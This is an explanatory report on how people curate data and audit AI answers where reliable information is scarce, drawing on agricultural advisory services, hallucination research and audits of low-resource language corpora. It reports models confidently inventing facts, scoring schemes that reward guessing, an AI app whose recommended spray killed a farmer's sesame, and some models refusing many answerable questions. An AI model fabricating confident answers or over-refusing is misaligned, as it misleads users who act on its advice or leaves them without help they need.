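# Human curation and auditing of AI outputs where data is scarce

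## What data scarcity, hallucination and human review mean

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Its predictions are mostly right on subjects with plenty of reliable writing. When there is little, as with a rare disease, a language with few books or the prices in a village market, the program tends to produce an answer anyway, in equally confident prose. The usual remedy is to have people either prepare and verify the information the program draws on or check its output. It is harder than one might expect to establish how well those people do.

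### A dose on a leaflet

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a bean farmer in Kenya has aphids and a bottle of insecticide, and she asks a chatbot how much to mix into a fifteen-litre sprayer. The right figure appears only in a local-language leaflet that the distributor packs with the bottle, not on any website. The United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) has guidelines on pesticide labels, with sections on such leaflets for small packs and on labels in more than one language.

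Suppose first that the chatbot is a bare language model. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* describes two stages in building one. In pre-training, the model learns to predict words from an enormous body of existing text, its training data. This data stops at a fixed cutoff date, and its errors and outdated passages carry over to the model. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a smaller, specialised set of examples, typically to make it follow instructions and be helpful. Neither stage included the leaflet. But the training data did contain thousands of sentences about mixing so many millilitres into so many litres, so the model can produce an answer such as "Use 20 ml" that reads as smoothly as a true one, even though it lacks the correct dose.

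That reply is a hallucination, which is fluent output that presents a false claim, or one its source doesn't support, as established. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) defines the term in much the same way. Even if twenty millilitres happened to be correct, the reply would count as a hallucination because the farmer received a guess that looked like a fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) repeats a common distinction between intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the user's prompt, and extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or the outside world. The farmer could spot an intrinsic one herself, such as a dose for a ten-litre sprayer when she had asked about another size, but nothing on her screen would show her that a dose for the right sprayer was wrong.

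Instead of hallucinating, a system can say "I don't know", which researchers call abstention, but this happens less often than one would like. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for and got three different, specific, wrong expansions. Such errors can occur even when all the training data is true, because models have trouble with facts that appear in it only once.

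Models have improved on this. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall in fields such as health, law and business, the best model as of December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, answers 79% of questions correctly. Its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, is 67, so it still answers roughly 12% of questions wrongly. The test also reports a "hallucination rate", which is wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, at about 4%. This rate reflects a model's willingness to decline to answer more than its knowledge, and a very small model, LFM3-1.7B, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. Such a benchmark can also only include questions whose answers its makers could find, which leaves out our leaflet.

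### Giving the system something to look up

Most advisory services use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system fetches relevant documents and then writes its answer from them. The system's knowledge base is the collection of documents and approved answers it searches. The grounding data for a question are the documents or records the system uses to answer it.

*Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes five such services in Kenya and in Bihar, India, and traces how a typical question is handled. A woman in Embu County phones and asks in Swahili when to plant her beans. Software turns her speech into text and translates it into English. A classifier labels the question as one about beans that needs a weather forecast, which the system requests from an outside provider. The language model finds planting advice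 in the knowledge base and writes a reply, which other software translates into Swahili and reads aloud to her. The whole process takes five to eight seconds.

If somebody has put the leaflet into the knowledge base, our farmer now has a good chance of getting her figure. If nobody has, the search will usually still return something, such as the dose for maize or a general page on spraying beans. *Sufficient Context* (2024) sorted questions by whether the retrieved text contained enough to answer them, and found that when it did not, the models of the time often hallucinated instead of abstaining. They also abstained less with retrieval than without it. A relevant-looking page seems to make a model more likely to answer, whether or not the page contains the answer. The same problem occurs in fields with far more money than smallholder farming. *SoK* (2026), a survey of retrieval systems,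 cites hallucination rates of up to 33% in commercial legal research tools that used retrieval. Collis and colleagues recommend retrieval but write that it "is not a full safety mechanism".

### Four kinds of scarcity

Data scarcity means having too little reliable training or grounding data on a subject, place, language or patient for the task. It can arise in four different ways, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

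There may be few examples in the training data. The five services in Kenya and Bihar worked fairly well in English, Hindi and Swahili, but struggled in Gikuyu and Bhojpuri, where the speech and translation tools were weak. Even in Hindi, coverage had gaps. Collis and colleagues describe how the software mistook a speaker's pronunciation of "mushroom" for the Hindi word for mosquitoes, so it searched for the wrong subject. Translation software turned one spelling of the word for paddy rice into "money". Both mistakes happened before the system looked up any facts about farming, so a perfect knowledge base would not have prevented them.

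There may also be no document to consult, because nobody has written down the advice for this crop in this district. In *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (2026), Singh, Ganesh and colleagues at the non-profit Digital Green object that retrieval assumes a comprehensive, well-maintained body of text, which local farming may not have. Advice written for one place often doesn't suit another. Rice growers in Bihar and in western Kenya, for example, face different pests and different pesticide rules, so somebody has to write the missing document for each place.

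In other cases the record exists but the system has no access to it. Examples include the leaflet, a shopkeeper's stock book, a research institute's licensed manual and a patient's file in another hospital. The teams that Collis and colleagues studied had to negotiate agreements for proprietary material, and several of them duplicated searches because no central list showed what existed. Getting access to such records requires a scanner, a contract or permission, and an agronomist is not much help with that.

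The last shortage is of experts who can judge what is correct. India has fewer than one agricultural extension officer (a government or non-profit adviser who visits farms) per 750 farmers, and Kenya has fewer than one per 1,000. The review team that Singh and colleagues describe had four members. They agreed more than 90% of the time on quantities such as doses and application rates. They agreed less on timing and on organic versus chemical methods, which Singh and colleagues attribute to legitimate differences of region and method. Hiring more experts would therefore solve only part of the problem, because some questions have no settled answer. The shortage of experts also makes the other shortages harder to fix, because the same people are needed to write the missing documents, check the chatbot's replies and visit farms.

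### Where people enter the process

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which an organisation assigns particular people to monitor a system and intervene when something looks wrong. Its framework mainly covers systems already in use. When data is scarce, much of the human effort comes earlier, so *From Automation to Collaboration* (Samu, Seum and Islam, 2026) surveys everything from dataset building to audits of finished output. People can do the following tasks, listed in the order in which work passes through a system.

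1. Audit the training text. Speakers of a language read samples of what a developer has collected in it and flag passages that are garbled, mistranslated or in some other language altogether. For the bean farmer, this affects whether the system can make sense of her question at all.
2. Write verified facts. An agronomist reduces the leaflet to a short statement of product, crop, dose and timing. Singh and colleagues give an example about rice: a first urea dose of 60 kg per hectare, 21 days after transplanting. Developers can fine-tune a model on such statements or store them for retrieval.
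3. Maintain the knowledge base. Most of the teams in Kenya and Bihar drew on dozens of sources, some on more than a hundred, and qualified staff had to read even the freely available ones to weed out what was wrong, outdated or irrelevant. The work never finished. A manufacturer changes a formula, and last year's correct dose becomes this year's error.
4. Check each answer before use. A reviewer reads the draft reply, and the farmer receives nothing until the reviewer approves or corrects it.
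5. Answer what the system cannot. Gaube and colleagues call this handover: the person takes over where the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. It works only if something marks the limit. A question that the system has answered confidently and wrongly never reaches the expert's queue.
6. Audit samples afterwards. Someone reads a selection of last month's conversations and looks for patterns. This comes too late for the farmers in the sample, though it may spare later ones.

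Curation is work on the data before the system produces an answer (roles 1 to 3). Output auditing is checking what the system has produced, either before use or on a sample afterwards. Handover doesn't fit neatly under either label, because the expert supplies an answer instead of judging one, but that answer can go into the knowledge base for the next person who asks.

Real systems blur these roles. *Pezego-HITL* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents a pest-advice service in Ghana that drafts a recommendation, checks it against a database of registered pesticides and dosage limits, and sends it to a local extension officer for approval. The service also stores approved advice. When a new question matches an old one on crop, pest and growth stage, and is similar enough in location and in the damage described, the farmer gets the stored text at once, with no officer involved. In a test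 on 1,240 simulated queries, about 60% of the answers came from the store. Reusing advice is sensible where officers are few, but it means that an officer would have reviewed only about four in ten answers afresh, while the rest relied on an approval given earlier for someone else's field.

### How anyone would know

Coverage is the share of outputs that a person reviews. Catch rate is the share of errors in those reviewed outputs that the reviewer notices and adequately corrects. A service with high coverage will look thoroughly supervised from outside, even if its catch rate is very low.

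Coverage is easy to count from a log, but measuring the catch rate takes someone else who knows which errors the reviewer missed. This requires a ground truth, the reference answer against which to judge an output. Singh and colleagues point out that many automatic tests of factual accuracy take theirs from Wikipedia, a web search or the documents that the system itself retrieved, and none of those contains the leaflet. Experts can write the reference answers, but that takes up their time. Developers can instead use an AI judge, a language model that grades another model's output. Li and colleagues did so after comparing their judge with human specialists, and reported an agreement of 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. That agreement is decent, but it covers only particular experts and cases, and a judge trained on little data about the subject may make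 the same mistakes as the model it grades.

Reviewers need to leave correct statements alone as well as catch errors. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), from an institute that is developing a commercial test of AI skills, treats checking AI work as a signal detection problem. The hit rate, much like the catch rate, is the proportion of errors that the checker corrects, and the false-alarm rate is the proportion of true statements that the checker changes. A reviewer who changes every dose will catch all the wrong ones but also spoil the right ones. When the institute tested its own marking scheme, it found that planting a fault by hand in otherwise good work was more informative than asking an AI to play a careless candidate. An employer could test human reviewers in the same way, by adding known errors to the queue and counting how many they correct. However, planted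 errors may be easier to spot than those a language model makes unprompted.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that people using older automated systems both overlooked problems that the system failed to flag and acted on its wrong advice. It also finds evidence of the bias when people use AI for medical diagnosis and other tasks, to a degree that varies with the task, the interface and how accountable the person is. A farmer in Anhui, China, seems to have shown a similar bias. According to press reports collected in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1654*, he went from scepticism to complete reliance on an AI app over about a year, then in July 2026 sprayed about 25 acres of sesame with a mixture it recommended. Most of the crop had withered by the next day. Agricultural technicians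 said the mixture included fomesafen, a herbicide unsuitable for blanket spraying on sesame. Nobody has publicly confirmed which product he used, and a single incident doesn't show how often this happens. TechRadar's *Farmer ends up killing 25 acres of his crops after trusting AI* observed that a call to the technicians would have been enough to save the crop, so the knowledge he needed was not scarce.

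AI suggestions can also sway professional reviewers. Samu and colleagues describe an experiment in which people labelling text saw suggestions from a language model. The suggestions made them more confident and brought their labels closer together but saved no time, and the pattern of scores indicated that the labellers were anchoring on the suggestions. Agreement between two reviewers who have seen the same AI draft is therefore weaker evidence than it appears.

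According to Gaube and colleagues, error detection depends on whether the error is detectable, whether the overseer can identify it, and whether the available interventions work. Data scarcity undermines the first two. An officer who has never seen the leaflet has little more to go on than the model, so 20 ml looks plausible to her too. She may approve it in good faith, and the log will then show a human check. Gaube and colleagues warn against making people responsible for preventing harm they have no power to prevent, and a reviewer with no reference to consult is close to that position.

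Each case that follows raises the questions of whether these people catch the errors and how anyone would know. User satisfaction cannot answer either question. In a survey of more than 800 farmers who had used the services in Kenya and Bihar, the average net promoter score, which measures how willing people are to recommend something, was 60, against a worldwide benchmark of 46 for digital farming services. That is an encouraging sign that farmers will use such a service, but it does not show whether the doses were right. For about a year, the farmer in Anhui might well have given his app a high score too.

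## Why language models invent answers about rare subjects

A model that has never seen the dose on the bean farmer's leaflet usually gives one anyway, partly for statistical reasons. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) worked out how often we should expect a well-trained model to make things up, and Kalai and colleagues extended the result in 2025. Both papers concern arbitrary facts that nobody could infer from a rule or pattern, such as a stranger's birthday or what somebody ate last Tuesday.

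### Facts that appear once

Suppose a training set contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 300 of them are singletons, meaning that no other statement in the set gives that person's birthday. The other 700 state facts that appear more than once, and Einstein's birthday might account for 50 of them. If one of the 1,000 statements is removed at random, there is a 30% chance that its fact is missing from the remaining 999. So the chance that the next statement of this kind contains a new fact is also about 30%. This is Alan Turing's estimate of unseen events, which I. J. Good published in 1953.

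The singletons indicate how much the training set left out. A model could memorise all 300 and answer those questions correctly. It has trouble with the roughly 30% of questions about people whose birthdays it never saw, because it has 365 candidate dates for each person and no reason to prefer one.

A language model asked for a birthday that was not in its training data could decline to answer, but pre-training fits it to imitate text, and people who write about birthdays mostly state them. A model that has learned to imitate text well is calibrated. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about three times in ten. Similarly, a calibrated language model gives each kind of statement roughly the probability with which it appears in real text. The model therefore names a date about as often as people do, and for an unseen birthday that date will be wrong 364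 times in 365.

Kalai and Vempala turned this into a lower bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%:

hallucination rate ≥ MF − Mis − 300·|F|/|H| − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents, each containing at most one fact. MF is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by n. Mis is the model's miscalibration, from 0 to 1. |F| is the number of true facts of this kind, and |H| is the number of plausible falsehoods.

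The 2025 version adds questions and the option of answering "I don't know". It also holds with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The model's error rate is err, and N is the number of training examples. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by N. |E| is the number of possible wrong answers to the question that has the fewest. The last term, δ, again measures miscalibration, by comparing how much probability the model and the training text each give to the answers whose probability under the model is above 1/|E|.

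For the 1,000 birthday statements, sr is 0.3 and |E| is 364, so the second term is about 0.005. But the third term is 2.4, which makes the bound negative, so it guarantees nothing. With the same proportions in a billion statements, the third term falls to 0.005 and the guaranteed error rate is about 29%, minus any miscalibration. The older formula gives no guarantee for birthdays at any size, because 300/364 is already 0.82. It suits facts with far more false versions, such as who ate what, where and when.

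N counts statements, not distinct birthdays. If the set held 1,000 different birthdays, 300 of them stated once and 700 stated ten times each, N would be 7,300 and the singleton rate only about 4%. The bound is an average over questions that come in the same mix as the training text, so it can be reassuringly low when most of that text is about famous people. A farmer who asks only about subjects that the text rarely mentions will get wrong answers much more often than the average suggests.

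### What the bound assumes and how to escape it

Both papers assume that the training data contain no errors. The 2025 model also assumes that each correct answer is equally likely to be any of the candidates, and Kalai and Vempala assume something similar about facts missing from the training data. Real text contains mistakes, which would raise the error rate, but also patterns, which lower it. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about arithmetic, or about facts that appear several times in its training data. Invented references to books and articles are therefore puzzling, because most real publications are mentioned in several places. Kalai and Vempala suggest that a model may lack the capacity to store them all. A pesticide dose presumably falls between arithmetic and a fact with no pattern, since similar products take similar doses. A guess would then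 be right more often than chance, but not often enough to rely on when spraying.

The bound also applies only to calibrated models. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know". It never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated because its output looks nothing like ordinary text. That would not matter to someone asking about a sprayer. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have had only pre-training. Retrieval can also avoid the bound. When a model has a source document, a checker can compare the answer with it and discard unsupported claims, so Kalai and Vempala find no statistical lower bound on hallucination in that case.

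Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) disagree, arguing in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* that hallucination is inevitable for every model. Their proof numbers all possible models and all possible questions, then defines the correct answer to each question as something other than the output of the model with the same number, so every model gets at least one question wrong. This definition of hallucination seems too broad for practical purposes because it counts any mismatch with the correct answer, even "I don't know". The proof also doesn't show how often real users would ask such questions.

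An older experiment directly tested how much training models need to memorise facts. In *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024) trained models from scratch on a database of facts, such as the names of tracks on an album. Each fact appeared once per pass through the data, and the models needed 20 or more passes to get close to their lowest error rates, when the usual practice was one or a few. Even then, the largest model was wrong about 5% of the time on facts it had trained on. Every model was wrong at least half the time on facts held back from training. A model of a given size made more errors when it was trained on more facts, because it had more to memorise. These models had at most 1.6 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and their only task was to fill in the missing part of a fact.

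### Training that rewards a guess

A base model can learn to abstain, but later training hasn't solved the problem. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers train their models to do well on. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, while abstaining earns nothing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

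"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold, t, with each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A correct answer earns one point, and abstaining earns none. At a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so a model that is 80% sure would expect to score 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 and does better to abstain. The paper recommends using this scoring in mainstream tests, because a few specialised hallucination tests will not outweigh all the others.

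A model can hallucinate much less often by declining to answer, without gaining any new knowledge. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, each described 38.8% of the subjects correctly. Llama hallucinated on 30.0% and Gemma on 58.7%, because Llama declined far more often. However, GPT-5 Mini declined about half of all the questions, which is not much use to someone who needs an answer.

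Fine-tuning can also teach guessing, even when every example is true. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, first tested which trivia questions a model, Llama 2 7B, could already answer. They then fine-tuned copies of it in three ways:

- With the correct answer to every question, the model gave more and more wrong answers as test questions became less familiar.
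- With "I don't know" as the answer to the unfamiliar questions, it increasingly said "I don't know" instead.
- With the same number of "I don't know" labels scattered at random, its abstentions had no relation to what it knew.

One explanation is that a model cannot easily connect an unfamiliar question to its answer, so it learns only what answers to such questions generally look like. In a multiple-choice experiment where the answers to unfamiliar training questions were always B or C, the model tended to choose B or C on unfamiliar test questions, regardless of the correct answer.

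Rewards had a similar effect. Kang and colleagues gave a model 2 points for a correct choice among four options and took away 3 for a wrong one, so a blind guess scored −1.75 on average. The model learned to guess when they also took away 3 points for abstaining, and to abstain when they took away none.

This finding is a problem for anyone who fine-tunes a model on facts written by experts, as Digital Green does with its agronomists' work. The rarer a fact is, the greater the need to add it, and the more likely it is to be unfamiliar to the model. The experiment used trivia and an old model, Llama 2, so the size of the risk today is uncertain, but checking that each example is true doesn't remove it.

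### Questions about things that do not exist

Hallucination on rare subjects is hard to measure because there are few reference answers to check against. *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) avoids this problem by using questions about things that do not exist, so any information a model supplies about them is made up.

The researchers built 62,411 made-up concepts from real ones. For technical terms, they spliced and swapped words, so "enteric" and "macromolecule" became "entermolecule", and "nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry". For names, they attached an uncommon phrase to a common pattern, producing names of events like the "Battle for Wagner". They then searched a collection of 3.4 billion documents and removed any concept that appeared there. A later web search on a subset suggested that 4.6% of the remaining concepts might exist, but removing those did not change the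 findings.

Jung and Gonen tested 23 models, six on the full set and the others on parts of it. An AI judge decided whether the model had abstained in each reply. In a check on 120 replies, the judge agreed with human annotators as well as the annotators agreed with one another. The table shows results for some of the models on a subset of invented terms.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it originate? | Where? |
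|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% | 69% | 85% |
| Mistral 7B | 30% | 55% | 32% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% | 1% | 4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11% | 51% | 6% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 40% | 22% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6% | 42% | 14% | 27% |

*Share of replies that did not abstain, from Jung and Gonen.*

Whether a model invents an answer depends heavily on how the question is worded. Gemini 3.6 Flash rarely claimed that an invented term existed when asked directly, but it explained about four in ten when asked what the terms meant. Real users seldom ask first whether a thing exists; a farmer who has misheard the name of a pest, for example, will ask how to kill it.

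Larger or specialised models did not reliably fabricate less. The larger Llama model made up meanings about twice as often as the smaller one. MedGemma, a medical model, fabricated much less than its general counterpart (47% against 90%), but a medical version of Mistral did worse than the original, and a legal version did worse still. Even responses that declined to answer sometimes contained false information about a related subject. Jung and Gonen found it in 17% of the 64 they read closely.

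To test whether any of these findings apply to real subjects, the study compared the invented concepts with rare ones, which appeared at most 15 times in the document collection, and common ones, which appeared at least 500 times. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, abstention rates on invented concepts had a correlation of 0.78 with those on rare concepts and 0.31 with those on common concepts, where 1 would be a perfect match. Models also abstained in similar ways on invented and rare concepts, while with common concepts they more often accepted that the concept existed and declined only to give the detail.

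So models seem to treat a rare disease rather like an imaginary one. However, the comparison measured only whether models answered, not how many of their answers about rare concepts were wrong. Some of the questions about rare concepts that models declined to answer also had a correct answer that would have helped the user.

### When the search returns the wrong page

Jung and Gonen noticed that web search often helped commercial chatbots recognise an invented concept, probably because the search found nothing. Rare but real subjects are harder because a search usually returns some results.

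In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) gave three small models the same questions with four kinds of retrieved text: supportive, degraded, missing and misleading. The models abstained reliably when the evidence was missing. When the text was misleading, they answered 41.6% of the questions despite explicit instructions to abstain when unsure, and 63% of those answers repeated the wrong name Setiawan had planted. The instruction makes abstention depend on whether the text seems sufficient to answer the question, and a misleading passage seems sufficient.

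Setiawan also tried a check for conflicts between the model's answer and the passage. It cut the share of misleading questions that the models answered to 13.3%, but it also discarded many correct answers. A different checker kept more of the correct answers but failed when the model's memory and the passage contained the same mistake. This seems quite likely for a subject with little documentation, where one error can be copied from page to page.

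Better searching reduces invented answers when the needed document is absent. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) tested systems on 400 questions in each of three datasets after deleting the passages needed to answer them. A system that searched partly by similarity of meaning refused 76.7% of the questions and hallucinated on 12.8%, while one that searched for explicit combinations of words refused 82.8% and hallucinated on 8.3%. Repeated failures of an exact-term search give the model a clearer sign that the document is missing, whereas a search by meaning keeps returning related passages. Both systems answered the remaining questions, about one in ten, correctly without the passages, but a model is less likely to do so when the question is about a dose that appears only in the leaflet.

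Documents can also contradict each other, as when last year's leaflet and this year's are both in the knowledge base. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) found that many models relied on one source without comparing it with the other. Claude Sonnet 4, now an old model, detected every contradiction and abstained, but it also had the highest rate of refusing questions it could have answered, at 26%. *SoK* warns that when a system searches in several rounds, a false claim from an early round can become the basis of the next search, which turns up material that appears to support it.

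How often a system declines to answer depends partly on how its makers set it up. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) compared three commercial retrieval systems that were correct on 97% to 98% of the questions they answered but declined questions at very different rates. CustomGPT.ai declined 11.1% of questions, OpenAI's system 3.3% and Gemini's 0.2%.

### Errors on facts that the model has

Models also make mistakes about facts they have demonstrably learned, so scarce data is only part of the explanation. Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, asked Llama 2 for the same fact in different words. It could complete a sentence about the expertise of Isaac Barrow, the seventeenth-century mathematician, but when asked for his professional field, it replied that this was unclear. In a sample of 200 errors, the type of error was not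 significantly related to the number of views of the subject's Wikipedia page. Less-viewed subjects had more errors overall, but the link was weak.

Newer evidence gives popularity a larger role. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The study counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to that point. It counted the fact as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it, two in each direction (for example, which band first played at the Boardwalk club, and where Oasis played their first gig). The best models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 25% to 33% of them without working through the problem first. Popular and obscure facts differed by only a few percentage points in storage, but often by more than 25 points in recall.

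On this evidence, a model often stores an obscure fact but can't recall it directly. Letting the model reason before answering recovered 40% to 65% of such facts. Reasoning may therefore help with rare subjects that have a Wikipedia page, but it offers little help with the leaflet, which the model never stored. On PhantomBench, the reasoning models often invented more than the others.

An answer can also be true but incomplete. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested 32 models on obscure questions for which the sources give more than one account. The strongest models almost always recalled one of the accounts, but even the best open model gave every account only 52% of the time. A reviewer who checks an incomplete answer against a single source will find nothing wrong with it.

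### Hallucination rates in late 2026

The best models now guess much less than they did a year ago. When Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced its factual recall test in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. In a spring 2026 ranking by Artificial Analysis, Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 17%. GPT-5.5 was the most accurate, answering 57% of all the questions correctly, but arrowtsx.dev's June post *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) put its hallucination rate at 86%, meaning that it guessed at most of what it didn't know.

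*Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that by November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest rate among the more knowledgeable models, at 4.2%. Artificial Analysis had meanwhile removed questions that had become too easy, so the rate can't be compared exactly with those from the spring. The change probably doesn't explain much of the fall, because the rate leaves out correct answers, and questions that nearly every model gets right therefore hardly affect it.

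Developers can evidently train a model to guess less, as Kalai and colleagues argued. But an advisory service on a tight budget may still be running a smaller or older model, for which the PhantomBench figures are probably the better guide.

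## Small languages: checking the text that models learn from

Kalai and Vempala's proof about rare facts assumes training data without errors, but in many small languages the training data are full of them. Much of the text that developers have labeled as being in one of these languages is in another language, is the output of a poor translation program, or is a string of product codes. A model learns from all of this text, so it is worth having someone read it before anyone checks a chatbot's replies in that language.

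### A hundred lines per language

Developers get most of their training text from web crawls, in which software downloads pages in bulk and a second program guesses the language of each. They used to judge this text mainly by whether it improved a model's scores in a few well-resourced languages. For *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) instead recruited 51 volunteers, who between them knew about 70 languages well, to audit five widely used collections by reading the text. Three of these collections (CCAligned, ParaCrawl and WikiMatrix) pair each sentence with a supposed translation, usually in English. The other two, OSCAR and mC4, group text by language, without translations.

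The researchers drew 100 random lines for each language they audited in a collection. One volunteer labelled each line as correct, a wrong translation, the wrong language or not language at all. The volunteer also marked correct lines that were only a word or phrase, or boilerplate such as a reference number. The researchers encouraged volunteers to forgive translation mistakes when most of the meaning came through, so the results, if anything, overstate the quality of the text. Of the 205 samples, 15 contained no correct line and 87 were less than half correct.

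| Collection | Languages audited | Correct, each language counted equally | Correct, weighted by size | Under half correct | None correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCAligned | 65 | 29% | 54% | 44 | 7 |
| ParaCrawl | 21 | 76% | 83% | 4 | 0 |
| WikiMatrix | 20 | 24% | 51% | 19 | 1 |
| OSCAR | 51 | 87% | 99% | 11 | 7 |
| mC4 | 48 | 72% | 93% | 9 | 0 |

*Results of the audit, from Kreutzer and colleagues.*

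The gap between the two percentage columns helps explain why the problem had gone largely unreported. Eight big languages supply over 63% of mC4's sentences, and their text is nearly perfect, so a random sample of the whole collection looks fine. Someone has to open the Hawaiian file to discover that much of it is in Twi, a language of Ghana.

Mismatched translations are harder to spot than text in the wrong language, and in WikiMatrix they made up about two-thirds of the average sample. One pair that the auditors found matches an English sentence naming Boris Johnson as prime minister of the UK with a Dutch one naming Mark Rutte as prime minister of the Netherlands. Both sentences were true when written, but a translation program trained on enough such pairs learns to produce sentences with the right structure and the wrong facts. Kreutzer and colleagues warn that this may encourage hallucination.

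Some volunteers had to judge languages they didn't know, using dictionaries and web searches. To see how well this worked, the researchers had non-speakers label lines that proficient speakers had already labelled. On OSCAR, their labels matched 98% of the time. On CCAligned, they matched 66% of the time with all six labels, and 79% when the only choice was between correct and incorrect. Kreutzer and colleagues call this strong evidence that good labelling isn't limited to people who know the language. The 79% figure seems weaker evidence than that, because so much of CCAligned was bad that marking every line as incorrect would have been right about 71% of the time, averaged across the languages audited.

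Non-speakers can still show with little effort that a file is rubbish. Checking a hundred lines took between two minutes and two hours. They can't tell natural writing from stilted writing, though, and the labels had no category for text in the right language that no native speaker would write. Such a category would cover a lot of machine translation.

In *MameLoshnLM*, Katz, Goldman and colleagues (2026) checked the Yiddish part of mC4. They searched for web addresses that marked a page as one of many automatically generated versions of the same site, ran a second language-identification program, and assessed hundreds of websites by hand. Only 42.2% of the pages came from known Yiddish sources. At least 29.8% appeared to be machine-translated, and another 21.9% were in Hebrew, which uses the same alphabet. The web-crawled text for Lombard, spoken in northern Italy, was even worse. *Chi nas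 dal soch el sent de legn* (2026) reports a manual audit which found that almost all of it was noise, other languages or repeated boilerplate.

### Greenlandic Wikipedia and the translation loop

Volunteers write and check Wikipedia, which in some languages is one of the few public sources of text. But an edition needs volunteers who speak its language, and Greenlandic has only roughly 60,000 speakers. In *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* (2025), a member of the Language Committee of Wikimedia, the movement behind Wikipedia, wrote that only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades. Most articles were short or unintelligible. People had filled the edition with output from experimental Greenlandic translation programs, and later from AI tools such as Google Translate, and much of it was nonsense.

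This can create a loop. A contributor translates an English article with a program that barely handles the language, then publishes the result on Wikipedia. Developers collect that language's Wikipedia edition as training text because Wikipedia is well regarded. The next translation program learns from it, and another well-meaning contributor uses that program to write more articles.

There is evidence for each step, though none of these studies traces a bad sentence through the whole cycle. The Greenlandic case documents the first step. For the second, *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2024) describes Wikipedia as a staple source for training multilingual models. Developers also used Wikipedia to train a program that sorts web pages by language, so a bad edition could affect which other pages they collect.

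The evidence for the third step is correlational. Kreutzer and colleagues compared their audit results for 21 languages with the quality of a translation model trained on CCAligned, WikiMatrix and similar data. The quality of translation into English had a correlation of 0.44 with the share of correct sentences and 0.66 with the amount of data. Its correlation with the product of the two, which is roughly the number of correct sentences, was 0.73.

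The Yiddish study gives a more direct hint. Yiddish takes many everyday words from Hebrew and Aramaic, and translation programs tend to replace them with Germanic ones. Such words made up 10.2% of the text from native sources in mC4 but only 3.6% of the machine-translated pages. When Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose model, translated English into Yiddish, these words made up 1.6% of its output, compared with 6.2% of the original Yiddish sentences written by native speakers. Katz and colleagues think the model is reproducing the impoverished Yiddish it probably learned from.

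Greenlandic Wikipedia relied on a single active administrator with academic expertise in the language to find and delete machine-made articles. On 12 September 2025 the committee accepted a proposal to close the edition and move any remaining content to the Incubator, Wikimedia's site for trial editions. It cited the risk of harm to the language and the lack of a community that could protect it. Closure prevents new nonsense from appearing in the edition but doesn't remove old articles from copies developers have already downloaded.

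An edition in the Incubator can be revived. The Nawat Wikipedia, in a language spoken mainly in El Salvador, spent 16 years there and was dormant for many of them. Global Voices' *Nawat language now has its own Wikipedia* (2026) describes how a group revived it by recruiting and training contributors. It became an official edition in January 2026.

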